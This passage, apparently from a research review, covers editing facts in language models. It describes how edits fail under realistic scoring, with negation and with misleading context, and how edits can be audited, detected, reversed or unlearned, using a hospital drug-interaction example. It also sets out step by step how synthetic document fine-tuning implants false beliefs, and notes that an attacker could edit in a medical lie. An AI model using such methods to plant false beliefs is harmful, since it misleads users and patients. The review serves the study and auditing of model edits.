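The right response to new information also depends on what else the model believes. Suppose every raven someone has seen is black, and she has seen every object in the world but one. If the last object turns out to be a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, seeing the apple would give her almost no evidence about ravens. A strange answer after an edit could therefore be a reasonable conclusion from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

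These problems make it hard to define a perfect edit, but a model that believes a correction should at least pass some simple tests.

### Tests that supply part of the answer

Yang and colleagues found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic tests, compared with a reported 96.8%. They traced most of the difference to how earlier studies had scored answers. The main cause was teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks each next word separately.

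For example, the correct answer to "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?" is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". An edited model might start with "Beyoncé". Under teacher forcing, the program marks that word wrong, replaces it with "BC", and has the model predict the next word. The model can then earn credit for "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad", scoring three out of five. Without these corrections, the same model would write "Beyoncé is the writer" and score zero.

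Teacher forcing also stops the model after the right number of words. Yang and colleagues measured this effect separately on Llama 3 8B. When they cut off each answer at the correct length, a separate model judged 95.4% of ROME's edits successful. When they let the edited model finish its answer, the success rate was 47.8%. Some models repeated the answer endlessly, and others contradicted it. Asked for the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, one began correctly with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

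Yang and colleagues drew the questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and, for each model, kept only those it had got wrong before editing. These real errors were harder to fix than the usual test cases, but not by enough to explain the gap. With realistic scoring, success on the older CounterFact benchmark also fell, from 96.5% to 55.7% on average across the editors and models tested.

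The 38.5% average is for Llama 2 7B, and success rates varied widely between editors. ROME succeeded on 58.5% of questions and MEMIT on 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores its changes outside the original weights, succeeded on 1.2%. A hospital that used ROME for a single correction would have a better than even chance of success on this test, but that is far too low for drug safety.

Most editing studies insert falsehoods, as CounterFact does, and Hase and colleagues cite an earlier result that false beliefs are easier to insert than to correct. They also warn that useful tests are getting harder to build, because better models make mistakes only on harder questions, where reliable answers are hard to collect. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) gathered more than 6,000 real language-model errors on 26 topics and found that most editing methods had limited success on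 its five measures, which included whether corrections carried over to related questions and held up under challenge.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

ROME and its successors attach a change to the last token of the subject's name. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that such edits link a name to an answer regardless of the words between them. They tested nine editors on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

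One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not". Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the word the edit targeted, such as "English".

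| Editor and dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| AlphaEdit, Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |
| MEMIT, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Values in the first column should be high, and those in the other two should be low. On CounterFact, adding "not" to the edit or the prompt made only a modest difference. A hospital that edited "D does not cause bleeding with B" into its assistant might therefore teach it that D does cause bleeding with B.

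Liu and colleagues conclude that editing works much like an adversarial attack, which finds the smallest change that forces a chosen output without changing what the model understands. The Wiki-Counterfact results don't fully support this, because there the edited models rarely gave the target word after "is not". The main results also compare edited models only with one another. Language models may handle "is not" badly even for facts they learned in ordinary training, in which case editing would not be the whole cause.

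A second test avoids this problem by asking the model whether the new statement is true or false. The correct answer is "true", so a model whose beliefs had changed should score well. On CounterFact, after editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of the edits but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%.

### When the old answer returns

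An edit can also seem successful but fail when the old answer appears in the input. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B to change its answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but went back to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

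Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. On CounterFact cases, the summaries brought back the old answer for 55.0% of ROME's edits, 52.8% of MEMIT's and 72.5% of AlphaEdit's. Questions brought it back for 34.5% to 38.4%. The researchers had selected cases in which the old answer could return, so these percentages are not estimates for edits in general.

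To find out why, they ran an edited model with and without the misleading opening and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Particular attention heads in the later layers supplied the old answer. ROME and MEMIT do not change those heads, because they edit only feed-forward weights in earlier layers. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model can often recall one fact through several sets of layers.

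Hospital records regularly contain this kind of text. A note that "the previous leaflet described D as safe with B" could bring back belief 1, even though the note's author meant to warn people about the leaflet.

### Agreeing without learning

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, gave models a multiple-choice test between their old answer and the new one. They call it "surface compliance" when an edited model writes the new answer but does not select it. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three editors: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then repeated the test with passages that supported one answer or the other.

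| Test | Before editing | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new answer | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Chooses the new answer | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Chooses it after reading support for the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Chooses it after reading support for the new answer | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the answers the model wrote far more than the answers it chose. AlphaEdit did well on both, so editing weights does not always produce surface compliance. But a passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's score with the same kind of passage. The edit apparently made the model more sensitive to its input in both directions.

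The last row is encouraging for hybrid systems. An unedited model that read a supporting passage chose the new answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any edited model did without a passage.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether people could change an edit later. They replaced the 1,000 new answers with conflicting ones, then restored the first set. AlphaEdit scored 56.8% on the restored answers, down from 79.4% after the first round, and RLEdit fell from 41.9% to 27.8%. UltraEdit lost only about three points, but its score was low to begin with. If a hospital installed a safety notice, withdrew it and then reinstated it, the final edit might work less well than the first. Doyle's truth maintenance system would return every label to its original state after the same changes.

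### What happens after many edits

A hospital making ten corrections a week would reach 25 in the third week and 1,000 in about two years. Singh tested 25 edits, applied one after another. With ROME, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had lost all the edits and all the unrelated facts in the test by the 25th edit. With MEMIT, GPT-J kept all of them at each recorded checkpoint. Singh had earlier attributed such damage to weight editors in general, but narrowed the claim to ROME after seeing this result.

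MEMIT succeeded at this scale but not in Yang and colleagues' longer test. The next table shows their results for Llama 3 8B with realistic scoring. They applied the 1,000 edits one at a time.

| Method | Success after one edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
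| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

GRACE preserved everything else because its edits almost never took effect. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but neither it nor fine-tuning reached 30% success at any batch size. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20, timing mattered because each new batch damaged the edits from earlier ones.

How well an edit works depends on the method, the facts and the model, as well as on the number of edits. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets separate pass marks for learning a fact, keeping it, and leaving unrelated answers alone, and allows at most five percentage points of damage to unrelated answers. ROME learned and kept its edits in all 13 settings tested but always exceeded the damage limit. MEMIT met the limit in one CounterFact test, with 2.1 points of damage, and AlphaEdit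 passed every requirement in a sequence of eight edits. On facts about recent events, MEMIT and ROME each caused more than 40 points of damage to GPT-2 XL after only four edits. MEMIT learned new facts better than ROME on GPT-2 XL, but worse on Llama 3.2 3B.

### A proposed explanation for the damage

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Across ordinary inputs, a layer's output varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A change that would be negligible in a direction with a lot of variation can overwhelm the normal variation in a direction with little.

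For *n* sample inputs, let σₖ be the singular value for direction *k*, so that σₖ/√n is the typical size of the signal in that direction. If an edit changes the output by cₖ in that direction, the relative change is

Rₖ = |cₖ| / (σₖ/√n) = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

Suppose an edit adds 0.01 in each of two directions, and the signal is normally about 10 in the first and 0.001 in the second. R is 0.001 in the first direction, so the change hardly matters there, but it is 10 in the second, where the edit is ten times as large as the signal. Real layers are even more uneven. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest.

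In the worst case, successive edits all push a weak direction the same way, and the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Edits could also cancel each other out, but Ren and colleagues found that the weak directions shift as edits accumulate, which may do further damage.

A large distortion matters only if the model uses that direction for something, and the mathematics doesn't show that it does. Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that others could disprove. In support, they report that edits were less reliable when R was higher, with correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance, so the theory may not explain why that editor fails.

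They also edited a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and compared the results with SCR, a simple system that retrieves corrections as text. The scores below are percentages for facts from zsRE.

| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Edited fact, successive edits | Related questions, successive edits | Unrelated questions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
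| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

After 100 edits, AlphaEdit had kept its edits and done little harm to the model's mathematical ability, while ROME had reduced that ability to close to zero. But the edited facts rarely helped with related questions. Sometimes the edited model produced the right next word, then returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned or invented an explanation to reconcile the two. SCR avoided most of this damage but answered more slowly.

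### Training on synthetic documents

The best evidence that a change to the weights can produce something like a belief comes from a slower method. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated texts that treat the new fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method works as follows:

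1. Researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with background and likely consequences.
2. A language model plans and writes varied documents set in that world, such as textbook chapters and news articles, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.
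4. They fine-tune the model on the mixture.

Hase and colleagues raised a problem with extreme edits. If someone made a model believe that the moon was made of cheese, nobody could say what else should follow, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. The description in step 1 can settle such questions in advance by stating what is true in the imagined world.

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested whether a model used the fact by giving it tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. They tested whether the belief survived a challenge by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. They also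 examined the model's internal representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish representations of true statements from those of false ones.

The main experiments implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit failed to produce beliefs that the model used consistently. Putting the fact in the prompt worked well in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that Claude was wrong. In Qwen3 32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

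The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it was designed for short facts. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single sentences and install them as separate edits. But real corrections often include conditions and explanations, and an editor that can't handle them is of limited use to a hospital.

The method was limited mainly by how plausible the false claim was. Models readily accepted invented news events, but their belief in obvious falsehoods was fragile. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

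An ordinary probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths and tested them on facts left out of that training. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five invented events set before the model's training data ended and all of those set after. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because a probe may be picking up something else about the synthetic documents. For instance, they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

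A correction about D and B should be among the easier cases, because it is plausible and fits what doctors know about other drugs. The old leaflets in the model's training data might still weaken it. The workload is a bigger obstacle, since correcting one fact with 40,000 documents takes far more work than a ROME edit, which took four seconds on GPT-J. Even if the hospital used fewer documents, someone would have to check them for new medical errors.

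*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that combines prompting with less training. The method trains a model on a few hundred documents per fact, with the relevant facts listed in the prompt each time, so that the model learns to treat listed facts as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the model gave up the beliefs more easily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

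### Which models, and whether anyone uses this

Most of the evidence on editing comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model in these studies was the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Slocum and colleagues found some signs that synthetic documents work better on larger models, but they are unsure whether the method will work on much more capable ones.

None of these studies reports that a frontier developer corrects facts in a deployed model by editing its weights. Zhao, Yin and colleagues did their work at Meta AI and state that it involved no deployment. Slocum's team, which included Anthropic researchers, presents its method as groundwork for future safety applications. Developers could be using such methods without disclosing it, so a hospital that buys a model would have to ask its supplier how it makes corrections.

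## Can an auditor see what is believed and what was changed?

Suppose patient P comes back to the hospital with a bleed, and an auditor has to find out why the assistant approved her discharge plan. The auditor needs answers to four questions:

1. What does the system hold about D and B?
2. Why does it hold that?
3. What has anyone changed, who changed it, and when?
4. Did the stored fact cause the approval?

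Asking the assistant whether D is safe with B helps only with the first question. Even there, an edited model's reply may mislead.

### Sources and histories in Wikidata

In Wikidata, a large working graph, anyone can open an item's page and read what the graph holds about it. As Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) explain in *SQuIREL*, each statement has its own node. Editors can attach qualifiers to it, such as a start date, and references to sources. If the hospital's store worked this way, the auditor would see that belief 1 came from the old leaflet, not just that someone had used the leaflet somewhere on D's page.

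Wikidata also accepts statements that contradict each other. In *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres describe this as a way to represent disputed or uncertain information, which makes the references essential. A store could hold both the leaflet's claim and the safety notice's, each with its source. Under Wikidata's guidelines, each statement should have at least one source, but volunteer editors have to check the sources themselves.

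Many Wikidata statements have no source. *Reference statistics in Wikidata topical subsets*, which compared copies of the graph from 2016 and 2021, found that about 68% had at least one reference. *RQSS*, a later project to score the references, put the share at more than 73%. Wikidata had about 1.7 billion statements by August 2022, so as many as 460 million may have had no reference. Some of these don't need one, since editors can leave common knowledge unsourced (*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, 2021).

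A statement that has a reference may also be poorly supported. Some references record only that a program copied the statement from another Wikimedia project, such as a Wikipedia edition, which Wikidata's policy does not accept as a source. *RQSS* cites an earlier study that found about 70% of the external English-language sources were relevant to the statement and about 80% were authoritative. By that estimate, about three in ten of these links would lead an auditor to a source that did not properly support the statement. *RQSS* gave the references in its own samples an average score of 0.58 on its scale from 0 to 1, with weak scores for completeness and verifiability.

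A count of references can also hide how few sources there are. Nwachukwu and colleagues therefore score an item by both the number of acceptable references, *N*, and the number of different ones, *U*. For an item with *S* statements, the score is

(0.5*N* + 0.5*U*) / *S*, up to a maximum of 1.

If D's page had ten statements and all ten cited the same leaflet, *N* would be 10 and *U* would be 1, so the score would be 0.55. With ten different references, the score would be 1. The difference matters to the hospital because one bad leaflet could make all ten statements false.

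In the 2021 study, about 86% of Wikidata references named a source that has its own item in the graph, and about 60% linked to a web page. If an unreliable leaflet has its own item, an auditor can list every statement that cites it with a single query. References explain only base facts, so for a derived fact, such as the approval of P's plan, the auditor would need a justification.

An auditor can see what was changed in Wikidata because its wiki software saves every version of a page, with the time of the edit and the account that made it. One group of researchers also compared 311 weekly published copies of the whole graph to recover the statements that editors had removed. An account that makes edits may belong to a bot, however. Schuster and colleagues counted 29.6 million references that use identifiers from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and suggest that a bot may be one reason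 for the high number. If a bot added a reference, the history shows which bot it was, but not whether anybody read the paper.

An ordinary program can also log which entries it read before it approved a plan. The auditor can then correct belief 1 in a copy of the store, run the same request again, and see whether the approval disappears. This is about as reliable a test as any of whether belief 1 caused the approval.

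None of these records shows that an entry is true, so even belief 1 could have a complete and accurate history.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

A neural network has no readable list of its beliefs. An auditor can question it or extract its answers as triples, but inspecting the weights requires knowing where to look. Causal tracing, which ROME's designers used to choose a layer to edit, seems to show where. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether the layers that tracing identifies are the best ones to edit.

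They used 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and computed two scores for each fact at several layers. The tracing score is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the program restores the feed-forward outputs around that layer:

(p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised),

where p is the probability of the true answer. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one part of the network raises it to 0.5, the score is 0.5. The editing score measures how far ROME raises the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

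(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

Facts were not reliably easiest to change where tracing located them. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing methods could change facts successfully in layers 4–9.

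The researchers then looked for a kind of edit that tracing would predict better. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject. The last task, which is almost the same as tracing, gave the clearest link, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggested that this is because each layer adds information to a running total, so a strong change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested short English prompts on models with at most 6 billion parameters, and warned that larger models might behave differently.

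Later work has mostly confirmed the result but disagreed about what follows from it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, argue that an editor doesn't need to locate each fact, because one fixed layer works nearly as well across a whole dataset as the best layer for each fact. With an improved version of ROME on GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer succeeded on 99.9% of zsRE questions, against 100% for the best layer for each fact. On a harder set of biographies, the fixed layer scored 82.6%, the best layer for each fact 89.0%, and a layer chosen by causal tracing 68.9%. They find the fixed layer by measuring how strongly each layer's weights respond to the old and new answers. This method helps an editor, but it doesn't show an auditor where any particular fact is.

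How well tracing predicts where editing works also depends on the model. Park and Jo compared tracing and editing results across the layers of two diffusion models and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

The best argument for localisation comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which looked for a mechanism instead of an effect on the output. The researchers used facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the network's internal states and noted the layers where accuracy rose sharply, which is probably where the network looks the fact up. Edits made by fine-tuning only those layers held up better in multiple-choice questions than edits placed by causal tracing, which often did no better than changing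 the whole network. Knowing where a fact is looked up may therefore make an edit more durable, even if it does little for the immediate success that the 2023 study measured. The classifiers worked because there were only three sports to tell apart, and the varied facts in CounterFact required a different, more laborious method.

An auditor also can't safely infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as representing truthfulness, and changing those heads did make its answers more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best possible change to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. They then tried changing 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each worked about as well as fine-tuning the entire model.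 Truthfulness is a general tendency, so the result might not hold for single facts, but the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found in factual recall suggests that it does.

Tracing is more useful for the auditor's fourth question, because it tests which internal states produced a particular answer. But the result may apply only to the exact wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", in layer 12 when the prompt began "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and in layer 20 for a third version. If the assistant approved P's plan while drafting a letter, the auditor would have to trace that letter, because tracing a direct question about D and B might identify different internal states.

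### Reading and reversing an edit

An auditor who has the weights from before and after an edit can easily find every changed number by subtracting one set from the other. Working out what the change means is harder, but edits by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have a regular mathematical form that reveals a lot about what was edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that the difference in weights contains a pattern specific to the edited subjects. In tests on Llama 3 8B, they identified over 99% of those subjects from a list of candidates that included the right ones.

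An auditor can use this to check a supplier's account of what it changed, but it also creates a privacy problem. If a hospital edited a model to remove the information that P takes B and then released the new version, anyone with both versions might learn that P was the subject of an edit, and could ask the old version about her. Sun and colleagues propose hiding the real subjects among decoys, which would protect P but also prevent the auditor from identifying which subjects were edited.

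An auditor will often have only the edited model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that classifiers trained on a model's internal states and output probabilities could reliably detect whether a given fact had been edited. However, the auditor would first have to suspect the right fact, and the study left open how to tell whether a model had been edited at all.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, recovered edited answers without first needing to suspect a particular fact. They made 600 practice edits to a model and trained the rest of the network to output the new answer when given only the edited matrix. For an edit about drugs D and B, the output would be "bleeding", without the drugs' names.

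They also tried to undo edits without the original weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts ordered by size, and a ROME edit tends to show up in the largest parts. They removed up to 15 of these largest parts and checked whether the old answer returned. The table shows their results for single ROME edits.

| Model | New answer identified | Same, for kinds of fact not in training | Original answer restored | New answer still given |
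|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Both methods worked less well on the newer models. The results in the last two columns are somewhat optimistic because they use the number of removed parts that worked best for each model. An auditor who didn't know the original answers could not choose that number this way.

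The same procedure can also hint at whether someone has edited a model. When Youssef and colleagues removed different numbers of parts and had the model continue unrelated text, edited weights produced more varied continuations than untouched ones, averaging 2.46 different outputs against 1.37 for GPT-J and 1.84 against 1.36 for Llama 3 8B. The gap for Llama is small, and an auditor cannot tell from a difference between averages how often a verdict on one model would be wrong.

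Edits are reversible partly because they leave much of the old knowledge in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) searched for a single set of weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, on one group of edits and tested it on others. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the model and the editor (ROME or MEMIT).

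The researchers' explanation is that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which outweighs the original fact in later attention layers. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was 35 times its normal size. Processing in the later feed-forward parts changed little. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so a developer might use such a mask to protect a model from tampering. They did not test AlphaEdit or learned editors such as MEND.

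For the hospital, this means belief 1 could still be in the weights after a successful correction. Reversing an edit would also restore the original answer, whether it was true or false. An auditor who found an edit about D but could not tell who made it would not know whether undoing it would remove an attacker's lie or a pharmacist's correction.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not leave such a neat pattern. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks that take another model's weights as input and estimate what its training data contained, whether it was fine-tuned, and which weights changed. When locating the changed weights, they had half the error of earlier networks of this type, but the tests used small models under controlled conditions.

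No method of this kind can recover who made an edit, when, or why, because the weights do not contain that information. Hase and colleagues noted that edit requests usually come without a source. A supplier would therefore have to keep a separate log with each request, the evidence for it, and a copy of the weights before and after the edit. Even a complete log would list only the intended changes, so the auditor would still have to test for side effects.

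### Does a citation show where an answer came from?

In a hybrid system, the store can have references and a history like Wikidata's, and the program can log every search. For P's discharge letter, the log might show that the assistant searched for "D interactions" at 10:14, received the old leaflet and cited it. The log cannot show how the network used the leaflet. The network might have written the same sentence from its weights and added the citation because the leaflet happened to match.

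Researchers therefore separate two properties. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the sentence, and it is faithful if the model actually relied on the passage to write the sentence. People can check correctness by reading. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang did this for four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). On average, 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence, and only 51.5% of the sentences had full support from their citations. Those products are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

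An auditor needs an experiment to tell whether a citation is faithful, because the text looks the same whether or not the model relied on the cited source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) that up to 57% of citations in their tests were unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation because the model in effect finds a source for an answer it would have given anyway.

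The auditor can test P's case by replacing the leaflet with the safety notice and generating the letter again. If the new letter warns about bleeding, the retrieved text probably determined the first one. If it still approves D, the weights probably did. Removing the leaflet without replacing it is less informative, because the leaflet and the weights may both have contained belief 1, and either could have been enough to produce the original letter. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor would need to generate each version several times.

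Some designs link the output more closely to the stored value. In a limited memory language model, the program copies the stored value directly into the text, so an auditor can use the log to see exactly where that value came from, or that the model never made a lookup. But the network still generates the words around the value, so a letter could quote the right interaction and still contain the wrong conclusion about it.

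### The legal right to correction

European law already assumes that organisations can find and correct the data they hold about a person. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and Article 17 gives them the right to have it erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. Under Article 19, the organisation must also tell recipients of the data about any correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

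A hospital with an explicit store can meet these duties by ordinary means. If P's record wrongly lists an addiction, staff can change the entry, note the correction and use the access log to find which clinics received the old version.

Complaints about chatbots have tested how the same rights apply to weights. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Blocking would have suppressed the date in outputs without removing it from the weights.

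In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, after ChatGPT told a man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his own children. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false claim might remain inside the model.

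Regulators first have to decide whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case by how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

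That test depends on the same technical evidence as the hospital's audit. A company that used ROME to edit out the false story could show that the chatbot no longer repeats it. But the reversal experiments suggest that the story could still be in the weights, and the man could not check because he has no access to them.

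## Can hazardous knowledge be removed?

Removing a fact is harder than correcting one, partly because a system may be able to infer it again from the facts that remain. Contraction therefore also removes supporting facts, such as the order for clotting tests that would still reveal that P takes B. A dangerous fact in a network's weights raises the same problem, but nobody has a list of the other facts from which the network could reconstruct it.

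### Facts that a model can rebuild

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the idea behind contraction into a test for networks. Let K be the facts a model knew, U the ones that an unlearning method removed, and R a set of rules. The method has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where Ω stands for everything the rules can derive from the facts that remain.

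In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone wants to remove from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, a user can ask for both and deduce the target. To prevent this, the method has to remove the target and at least one of the other two facts. Wu and colleagues score recall, the share of a minimal set (here, the target and one other fact) that the method removed, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept. Suppose the model contains ten facts. Removing only the target gives a recall of 50%. Removing all three facts raises recall to 100%, but accuracy is 87.5% because the method also removed one of the eight facts it should have kept.

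The team tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had learned 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. All four methods could remove a target fact on its own without much damage. When the target also had to be impossible to deduce, they either did not fully succeed or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts, even with only one target. Larger models did better. For more than half of the facts, the team's program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove, so someone would have to choose among them, much as AGM requires a selection function.

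In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which facts to remove. Their program questions a model about the target and reads from its internal states names that its answers left out. A language model then checks which chains of facts support the target. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, the program picks the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

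Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which the model can infer through either parent. In this invented example, the model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father, 70% to Arthur being Ginny's father, 80% to Molly being Ron's mother and 60% to Molly being Ginny's mother. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes both facts about Ginny (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3). The model then loses the information about who her parents are, which is a large loss for hiding one relationship. Wang and colleagues report that cutting the chains made models forget more deeply than removing only the target, and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. The search took about 80 seconds per target. The method's main weakness is that it can cut only the chains the search finds.

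*KnowledgeSmith* found that unlearning a fact mostly failed to change related facts, while editing often changed too many of them. However, its version of unlearning replaced the old answer with a new one instead of just removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that models know some facts poorly to begin with, so a test that ignores this can overstate how much knowledge a method removed.

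### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a low score suggests, but does not directly show, that a model would be less useful to an attacker. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

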